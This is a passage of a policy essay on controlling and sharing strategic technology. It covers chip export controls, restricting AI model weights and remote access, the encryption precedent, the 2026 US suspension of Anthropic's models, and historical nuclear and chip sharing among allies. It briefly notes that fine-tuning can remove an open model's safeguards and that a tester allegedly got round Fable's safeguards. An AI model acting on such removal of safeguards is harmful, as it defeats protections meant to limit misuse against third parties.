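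China was already seeking self-sufficiency before the controls. It set up a large national fund for chip companies in 2014 and made domestic chips a target of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls can therefore account only for the acceleration since they began. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have matched foreign chips in 15 years without controls and will do so in 10 with them. The controls would then keep China short of computing power for ten years, after which the United States would lose five years of sales and influence. Whether that trade is good for the United States depends on whether AI decides the balance of power within those ten years or spreads as slowly as electricity did.

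| What to observe | If controls mainly buy time | If they mainly speed self-sufficiency | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of the AI chips China makes each year | It stays far below what China would have imported | It approaches that amount | Output is rising, but there is no reliable total |
| What Chinese companies buy when they have a free choice | Nvidia's chips | Chinese chips | Smuggling suggests Nvidia's, but Beijing restricts the choice |
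| Chinese EUV machines | None in regular production before the 2030s | A working machine sooner | Reuters reported a prototype in December 2025 that had not yet made working chips |
| The gap between Chinese and American AI as models need more computing power | It widens, especially in the number of users served | It stays small or closes | No clear trend in the gap between the best models |

Raw chip counts can overstate China's progress. A million weak chips may provide less computing power than 200,000 strong ones, and chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC's components or stockpiled foreign memory are poor evidence of what China can make alone. Even an accurate count would not show how fast China would have advanced without the controls. Solar panels and batteries, which nobody denied to China, offer a rough comparison. China came to dominate both industries through subsidies, competition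 and a huge home market, which suggests that it would have pursued advanced chips with or without an embargo. But neither industry depended on a machine as hard to copy as ASML's.

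## Restricting or releasing AI models

Once an AI model's weights are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and the developer cannot get them back, so a government can do little about a model that people have already downloaded. But most people who use the strongest models never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, and the developer can stop answering, so a government can cut off foreign users of a closed model within hours.

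### What a government can restrict

| Object of control | How a government can restrict it | What weakens the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Require a licence to send or publish the file | Theft, or someone else's release of a similar model |
| Remote access | Order the developer to block some users | Resellers, false identities and rival suppliers |
| Technical knowledge | Restrict training methods, technical help and unpublished research | Publication and rediscovery |
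| People | Limit whom developers hire, or where researchers travel | Researchers leave, or never come |

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the easiest fit for American export law, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, because the law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

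Export controls are harder to apply to remote access. They have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use. The government could also argue that a model's answers are controlled knowledge if they explain how to carry out a cyberattack. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, those answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that such "potential access" does not count as releasing technology.

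Besides limiting chip exports, the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule would have controlled model weights for the first time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open ones, because a foreign buyer could download an equivalent. Open-weight models are now about three months behind closed ones, so such an exemption would free most closed models from control within months of their release.

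### The precedent of encryption

The United States has tried to restrict software before. Until the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and intelligence agencies hoped the export controls would let them keep reading foreign communications.

In the 1990s American companies could usually export encryption products only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key by trial and error in eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could buy at home had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

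Strong encryption spread abroad despite U.S. export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon crossed the border over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The export rules covered software but not printed books, so supporters published the program's code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies were also selling hundreds of encryption products. American firms complained of lost sales, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect customers' card numbers. The U.S. government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

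For about a decade, the controls discouraged companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products, which may have been what the intelligence agencies wanted most. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore go a little too far when they say without qualification that the controls failed. The controls also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old weak keys.

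| Why the encryption controls failed | Does the same apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Anyone could copy the software | Yes for open-weight models, but not for models that stay on the developer's servers |
| One programmer with a home computer could write it | No, because training a leading model takes a huge cluster |
| Researchers had published the mathematics | Partly: leading developers hide their methods, but others match their results within months |
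| Foreign companies offered substitutes | Yes, above all Chinese developers |
| Businesses at home needed the product and wanted to export it | Yes, and defenders also need AI to find flaws in their software |
| Courts began to treat computer code as speech | Unsettled |

The cost of training is the biggest difference, but it limits access only to models that nobody has published or stolen. Running a published model is far cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. Those chips cost roughly $400,000, and renting them for a few hours costs far less. A criminal group could afford to run the model this way, but a teenager with a laptop could not.

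A copied AI model also falls behind the leading models within months, whereas Zimmermann's encryption program stayed useful for many years. A short delay therefore achieves more with AI than it did with encryption, as long as defenders use the time to fix their software.

The legal position is less clear. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though he considers it uncertain whether weights count as speech. The encryption cases concerned code that programmers write and read, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

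### The American restrictions of 2026

The US government became interested in controlling models after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities in April 2026. The White House planned an executive order for May, but cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that technology leaders had objected by telephone. Some critics of the draft feared that voluntary reviews would turn into compulsory licences.

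President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days come before this first limited release, and the public release may come later. The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

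At first this looked like a small change. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* pointed out that most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further. Its letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

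The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make it work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a tester had asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor, already known ones that other public models could also find. If this account is right, the government mistook an ordinary defensive task for an attack. The two are easy to confuse because a model has to find a flaw before anyone can repair or exploit it.

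On 26 June a second letter allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on the same day as the second letter. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it first gave the model to only about 20 organisations, which, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration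 had cleared a broad launch.

### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argues this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Together, the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it, though no single step created a licence. Conner treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. He also fears that an administration could show favouritism by secretly giving a new model to its own party before an election, or by holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

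Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Cato considers the arrangement worse than formal licensing because a company has no published rules to follow and no clear way to challenge a decision.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a CNBC report from July 2026, describes officials deciding which companies could use new models early. It also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

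The disclaimer in the June order does little to settle the argument, because it covers only one section of that order and leaves in place the older export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. For 18 days, two American models needed a licence. No law has required one since, so the test is what happens to a developer that refuses. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused and the order followed. This is only one case, but other developers would be unwise to ignore it. OpenAI's delay, by contrast, lasted less than two weeks, which is short for a licensing process and well within the ordinary range of product delays.

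The system is still unclear. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left developers of open models out of the preview. In September, after a lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, over records about the framework. By early November, the administration had declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

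Anthropic and Conner both accept that a government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model. They want Congress to write the rules, so that companies know the standard and can challenge a decision in court. This would probably make the government slower to act, which is a real drawback if attackers have already started using a model. Conner would therefore let the government restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and review by judges.

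### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Foreigners could therefore keep using models that run in China, whereas the American order of June cut off remote use.

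The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers. This avoids the main mistake of the encryption controls, which were meant to stop foreigners from getting what they could already download. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

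Even a simplified licence would let Beijing stop a release before it became irreversible. Before the draft appeared, Woodward and Rogoyski had warned that countries relying on Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American restrictions would be exposed if China changed its policy. They could keep the models they had downloaded but could not count on getting newer ones. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft did not immediately end open releases, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after it appeared.

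### Sharing with everyone

Publishing a model's weights makes it available to allies, rivals and criminals. Supporters of open release accept this because they think the benefits are larger. Researchers can examine the model and publish their findings without the developer's permission. Universities and small companies can adapt it to their own languages and needs. It also can't be switched off from abroad, as Fable 5 was for users in June.

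An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, so they will build on open ones. If the United States stopped its own developers from releasing open models, it probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This argument is persuasive for American models no stronger than the best Chinese open model, but much weaker for a model ahead of anything China has published, because releasing it would give rivals capabilities they lack.

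The main objection to publishing a model is that nobody can recall it afterwards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, acknowledge that open release benefits research and access, but note that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on their own examples. Public scrutiny also helps less than it does with ordinary software. When researchers find a flaw in a web browser, users install the repaired version to protect themselves, but someone who wants a model for cyberattacks has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

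Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so developers have good reason to test the model for longer first. Suppose an open model would bring benefits worth 1 unit a month but has a 5 per cent chance of having an undetected ability that would do 200 units of harm. Further testing that would find this ability 60 per cent of the time prevents 6 units of harm on average (0.05 × 0.6 × 200), so a delay of up to six months is worthwhile. If another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model, the delay is worth less because much of the harm will happen anyway. A developer that keeps its weights private can release sooner, because it can still withdraw the model.

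Governments have few good options once a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, since both training and running a model require them. In the summer, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for Chinese developers allegedly training on the outputs of American models. A ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using Chinese models but would not stop attackers elsewhere. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that governments should not ban open models but should require their developers, like those of closed models, to reduce foreseeable risks.

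### Removing dangerous skills before release

Moonshot tried to reduce those risks by removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October and made available for download in November. British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on its previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop that model from attempting cyberattacks. Safeguards teach a model to refuse, and users can train it to stop refusing, but a model that has never learned a technique has to learn it before it can use it.

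There is some evidence that filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, but they could still use it if a user supplied it in the request.

Moonshot's results were more modest. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which doubled its failure rate. But the earlier Kimi K3 had scored only 33 per cent, so the new model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

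Cyberattack skills are probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge of dangerous biology, because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can repair code can also work out many attacks without being trained on them. Removing that ability would ruin the model for most of its users.

Even after Moonshot's filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed model Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. In June, the Commerce Department had considered Claude Mythos 5 too dangerous for any foreigner to use without a licence. Less than five months later, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

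## Sharing military technology with allies

Publishing an AI model's weights gives them to everyone. Governments more often share a military technology with a few chosen partners, and even then they give up part of their own lead. A partner may also become an enemy. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union supplied China with key parts for plants to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. By the late 1960s Soviet leaders were considering an attack on China's nuclear arsenal.

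Governments share military technology partly so that their allies can do more of the fighting. An ally with access to a technology may also decide not to build its own version, which the supplier could not control. Exports bring in money and make the buyer dependent. A country that buys a nuclear power station may need the supplier's fuel and maintenance for forty years. Russia lent Belarus $10 billion to build its first nuclear power station. A supplier can also burden an enemy without fighting it, as France did when it helped Israel develop nuclear weapons while both countries opposed Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt.

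The risks of sharing can be as large as the benefits. Every partner adds people who might leak the technology. The partner may also copy or sell it, or draw the supplier into its wars. In the 1960s William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, doubted that the United States could choose which countries got nuclear weapons, or stay out of a conflict where those weapons mattered. Dalton (2026), writing in The Washington Quarterly, thinks this reasoning has guided American policy ever since.

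The motives for sharing also conflict. A government that wants a strong ally should teach it to make the technology, while one that wants a dependent ally should supply only finished products.

### Britain and the bomb

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, in September 1941. Its scientists were then ahead of the Americans, and Britain showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how quickly Britain lost that lead. A year later, it could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant, the American project had grown enormously, and American officials saw little reason to let the British join.

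In August 1943, Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed on how the United States and Britain would cooperate on the atomic bomb. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. Scientists working on the same research problems would exchange information fully, but for large plants the two sides promised only "ad hoc arrangements" that would help finish the bomb quickly. British scientists therefore joined the work at Los Alamos, but Britain had no general right to learn how to build the plants, which were the most expensive part of the project.

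This gap caused a dispute as soon as the war ended. In November 1945 the two governments and Canada declared that they wanted "full and effective cooperation". Prime Minister Attlee thought this covered the design of plutonium plants. President Truman replied that it covered only basic science, according to a State Department memorandum by Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. It restricted sharing nuclear information, even with allies, with a maximum penalty of death. Congress passed it without knowing the Quebec terms. Roosevelt had also promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war, but never told anyone in his government.

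Britain still had uranium ore that the United States needed. The two countries had divided new ore equally since July 1946, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain accepted a new arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore and ended the British right to consent before the bomb was used. In return Britain received information in nine agreed areas, but Arneson acknowledges that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. By the time Britain asked for complete collaboration, after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, it had already given up most of the ore, its best source of leverage.

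Fuchs, the Manhattan Project spy, confessed in early 1950, when he was a senior physicist in the British programme. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951. These cases gave opponents of sharing a strong argument. But Fuchs had gathered his most damaging material at Los Alamos during the war, so the McMahon Act came too late to protect it.

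Britain secretly started its own nuclear weapons programme in January 1947. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested a fission bomb in October 1952 and its first thermonuclear devices, which get much of their energy from fusing light atoms, in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American leaders felt vulnerable. Prime Minister Macmillan used the moment to propose that Britain and the United States pool their efforts.

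Congress amended the law in 1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July. The new law allowed the fullest sharing only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter reported at the time that only Britain would qualify. The agreement did not let Britain buy complete weapons, as Macmillan told Parliament (Hansard, 1958), but an amendment the next year let it buy parts other than the warheads. When the two countries' experts compared designs, the Americans were surprised by how much the British had worked out alone.

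The McMahon Act thus delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. Continued sharing probably would not have prevented it either. In 1941, when cooperation was still on offer, Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Denial strengthened the case for a British bomb, but some British leaders wanted one anyway. Britain was also unusually well prepared, because its scientists had brought home tacit knowledge from Los Alamos. An ally without that experience would have found the same embargo much harder to overcome.

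Under the 1958 law, other allies had to build a bomb without American help before they could receive any. France tested one in 1960, and from 1974 the United States secretly gave the French programme technical guidance.

Britain gained a great deal from the agreement but became more dependent on the United States. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes how the United States cut back its help between 1963 and 1971 and British officials worried about relying on it too much. British submarines now carry American Trident missiles with British-built warheads. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls the agreement the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has. A 2024 amendment, the tenth, removed the need to renew part of the agreement every ten years.

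### Sharing the mission but keeping the weapon

Most NATO allies receive protection instead of nuclear technology. Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard them, and coded locks called permissive action links prevent unauthorised use. If the American president authorised their use in a war, allied pilots could drop some of them from allied aircraft.

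NATO's nuclear sharing gives allies a role in planning and a share of the risk, but no nuclear weapons of their own. The arrangement is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons or control of them. The United States argues that it transfers neither in peacetime and that the treaty would no longer bind it in a general war. Many states without nuclear weapons reply that training Dutch or German pilots for nuclear missions violates the spirit of the treaty, if not its wording.

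The system works only if allies and enemies believe that an American president would risk American cities to defend European ones. Doubts about this led President Macron to make a related offer on 2 March 2026, which he called *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. Allies would join French nuclear exercises, and France could temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). He also announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992, which CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* treats as a turning point for European security.

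France would keep command and control of its weapons, and Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) lists preventing proliferation among the aims. Allies would get less than under NATO sharing, since their own aircraft would not carry French bombs, but they would gain a second government that might respond to an attack. If Moscow thought that Washington and Paris each had a 30 per cent chance of retaliating, and that they would decide independently, it would face a 51 per cent chance that at least one would retaliate. This supports Macron's claim, reported in the Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée*, that the plan complements NATO. However, France has a few hundred warheads against Russia's thousands, and Macron's successor could drop the policy after the 2027 election.

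Some strategists would go further and let trusted allies build their own nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* reports that this debate resumed in 2026, partly because Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, had discussed the idea before taking office. Colby has since said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation. Public debate about national nuclear programmes has nevertheless intensified in several allied countries in Europe and Asia, so the protection offered to allies evidently does not satisfy everyone.

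### Which states help others build a bomb?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig asked in *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) why any state would give sensitive nuclear assistance to another. He defines such assistance as help with weapon design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that can produce it. Help with power stations or research reactors does not count.

Kroenig argues that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states most. Once a country has a bomb, a state that could have invaded it loses that option and much of its power to threaten it. An ally with its own bomb also needs less protection and is harder to influence. A weak or distant state has no such power to lose. Kroenig therefore expects a state to help another country get nuclear weapons when the helper could not invade that country, when the two share an enemy, and when the helper does not depend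 on a superpower that could punish it.

French nuclear help to Israel fits Kroenig's theory well. France built a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona and supplied a weapon design, and it could not have projected much power into the region after the failed Suez operation of 1956. China's help to Pakistan in the 1980s also fits, since both saw India as an enemy. Soviet help to China does not fit the first condition, because the Soviet army could have invaded China. Kroenig attributes that help to the two countries' common enemy, the United States.

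A companion study, Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), tests whether such help works. Using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, it estimates that sensitive assistance multiplied a country's chance of getting the bomb in a given year by about eight. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the estimate is about four. The second comparison is fairer, because countries that want a bomb are more likely to seek help, but it is very uncertain. The published standard error implies a range from 1.1 to 17.

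The numbers are uncertain because there are few cases. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, three of them after sensitive assistance. Kroenig lists twelve recipients. Four (China, Israel, Pakistan and later North Korea) built weapons, and the other eight, including Japan and Brazil, did not. Some cases are also hard to classify. In his text, Kroenig cites Egypt as a country that failed after suppliers turned it down, but his table lists French help to Egypt with plutonium from 1980.

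Leon Sigal's review of *Exporting the Bomb*, the 2010 book that followed, raises a problem central to alliances. Kroenig leaves out American help to Britain and France on the grounds that both already had the bomb and received help only with delivery systems. The second reason is wrong for Britain, which received information on nine American weapon designs. Kroenig's logic can still explain the case. By 1958 the United States had already lost whatever influence it would lose to a British bomb, so sharing would do less harm than in 1946 and could win some of that influence back. Sigal also doubts that strong states oppose proliferation as fiercely as Kroenig claims. Washington tolerated brief, tightly controlled inspections at Dimona, and later put Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan ahead of stopping the Pakistani bomb.

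Others think Kroenig underrates money. George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb* argues that payments held Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network together, even if Pakistani leaders also saw strategic gains. Kroenig's data cover governments, so they are poorly suited to explaining a network of private dealers. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, objects instead that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has drawn attention away from how such assistance can help prevent proliferation. For example, a supplier can require inspections in exchange for fuel or reactors.

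### How allies learned to make chips

American companies did most of the sharing in microelectronics, usually for profit. Their government encouraged it because it wanted Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to be prosperous and stable during the Cold War. In the 1950s AT&T licensed the transistor to many firms, including the small Tokyo company that became Sony. In 1976 RCA licensed a chip-making process to a Taiwanese government institute and trained its engineers. In 1983 Micron licensed a memory-chip design to Samsung. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987, brought tacit knowledge from his 25 years at Texas Instruments.

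The United States got cheaper chips and allies whose industries could pay for their own defence, but it also got competitors. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms dominated memory chips, and Intel had abandoned the memory business it started with. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory panel warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign suppliers. Two years later the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

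Japan never did this, and its lead faded as South Korean firms undercut its companies. Dependence on Taiwan is more serious because a third country, China, could stop the supply with a blockade, even though Taiwan's government has strong reasons to keep supplying the United States. Some Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield" that gives Americans a reason to defend the island. Taiwan therefore has a motive to keep its most advanced production at home, while the United States wants more of it in Arizona, where TSMC now makes chips.

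Because the chip industry has spread abroad, the United States also needs its allies' help to keep chip-making tools from China. It would have needed less help if it had kept the whole industry at home, but it would have had to pay for every stage of the work.

### The FSX fighter

The fear of creating a competitor dominated the dispute over the FSX, a fighter that Japan planned in the 1980s. Japan wanted to design the aircraft alone, but American officials pressed Japan to buy or adapt an American one. In 1987 Japan agreed to develop a modified F-16 with the American company General Dynamics.

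When the agreement reached Congress in 1989, critics asked why the United States should teach aircraft design to Japan, which had a huge trade surplus. Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator, wanted Japan to buy finished F-16s instead. The Bush administration then negotiated firmer terms with Japan. American firms would get about 40 per cent of the production work, and the United States would withhold some engine technology and the code that controls the aircraft in flight. Congress still passed a resolution adding more conditions. President Bush vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

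Japan wrote its own flight-control software. The aircraft, renamed the F-2, entered service in 2000, late and at several times the price of an F-16. Japan bought 94 of the roughly 130 it had planned. Lockheed, which had taken over General Dynamics' fighter business, in turn learned Japanese methods for making wings from composite materials.

The critics' main fear, that Japan would become a serious rival to Boeing, did not come true. Mitsubishi cancelled its own regional airliner in 2023 without delivering one. But withholding the code, like the McMahon Act, pushed a capable ally towards doing the work without the United States. Japan wanted the freedom to modify its next fighter without US approval, and in 2022 it chose to develop that aircraft with Britain and Italy.

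### What allies share in AI

The United States now promotes AI exports much as it once promoted nuclear reactors. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and diplomacy. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, though in practice this makes them rely more on American AI. The largest early customers, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, are from countries that are not US treaty allies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each company.

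In December 2025 the United States and partners including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia signed the Pax Silica declaration. The signatories promised to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, but took on no binding obligations. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, took part in the launch but did not sign.

AUKUS, a 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, goes further into military use. Its first part will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers technologies such as AI and autonomous systems. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew a mixed group of drones that used AI to find and track military vehicles. They retrained the models during flight and swapped them between one another's aircraft. The partners have also worked on shared algorithms that help patrol aircraft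 process signals from underwater sensors. In 2024 the United States exempted most defence trade with Britain and Australia from individual licences, though technologies on an exclusion list still need them.

These projects share fairly narrow military models. For the strongest general models, most allies have only what ordinary customers have, which is access through the developer's servers. The arrangements in this section differ greatly in how much an ally would keep if the supplier changed its mind:

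| Arrangement | What the ally has | What the supplier can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| US–British nuclear agreement | Its own warheads and the means to make them | New design information, materials and missile support |
| NATO nuclear sharing | Aircraft and trained crews | The bombs |
| French forward deterrence | A part in exercises and visits by French aircraft | The weapons and the decision to use them |
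| Japan's F-2 fighter | The aircraft and most of the skills to build it | American parts and secret software |
| Exported AI chips | Working hardware | New chips and technical support |
| Closed AI model used over the internet | Nothing it can run alone | The whole service, within hours |

### Withdrawal and leakage

In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that relying on foreign models is a serious weakness for a country. But they note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so the danger lies more in the future than in the present.

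Most allies have too little computing power to build a national alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend a mixture of measures: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on computers the allies control, keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling resources with neighbours.

The British nuclear case suggests how to write such a guarantee. Roosevelt's 1944 promise was worthless because it was secret and had no legal basis, and the phrase "full and effective cooperation" failed because each side read it differently. A useful guarantee would name the models or level of ability it covers, require notice before any withdrawal and have congressional approval. Allies should also be slow to give up whatever the United States needs from them. Lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, South Korean memory chips and Taiwanese chip factories give their countries more bargaining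 power than uranium gave Britain, because new ore deposits were easier to find than a replacement for ASML would be.

The supplier's fear of leaks is also reasonable, because an ally that runs a closed model in its own data centres adds places from which the weights could be stolen. Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 10 per cent with five sites and 33 per cent with twenty. Access through the developer's servers avoids most of this risk, but the ally could then lose its access if the supplier withdrew it.

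Both dangers are smaller for AI than they were for the bomb. A stolen model soon falls behind newer ones, and an ally that loses access can switch to an open-weight model. That option is least reliable in a crisis, because switching takes time and the best open model comes from China, which many of these allies are arming against. A sensible compromise would be to place copies of a slightly older closed model at a few well-guarded allied sites. The supplier would risk little, since open models will soon match the older model, and the ally would still have a working model if Washington cut the connection.

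## Sharing safety methods and warnings with rivals

Soon after the United States developed permissive action links, the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, it described them publicly, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. Each country had an interest in helping the other secure its weapons, even those aimed at its own cities, because an accident or a rebellious officer in either country could start a war that destroyed both. A government also has less reason to fire early in a crisis if it trusts its opponent to keep control of its missiles.

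### How the locks and sensors work

A permissive action link in a weapon's arming circuits blocks the signals needed for a nuclear explosion until someone enters the right code. Higher commanders send the code to the crew guarding the weapon only when they authorise use. Early versions were little more than combination locks that technicians added to existing weapons. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead, where they are hard to bypass, and lock the weapon after a few wrong guesses. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief with ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

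An environmental sensing device protects mainly against accidents. It keeps the arming circuit disconnected until its sensors detect the conditions of a real attack, such as the hard acceleration of a missile launch followed by free fall. A warhead that falls off a lorry does not go through that sequence.

Some accidents resemble an attack, so weapons need several independent safeguards. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two thermonuclear bombs. One opened its parachute and went through most of its arming steps, as if the crew had released it over a target. A switch still in the safe position prevented a nuclear explosion.

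### Objections to helping

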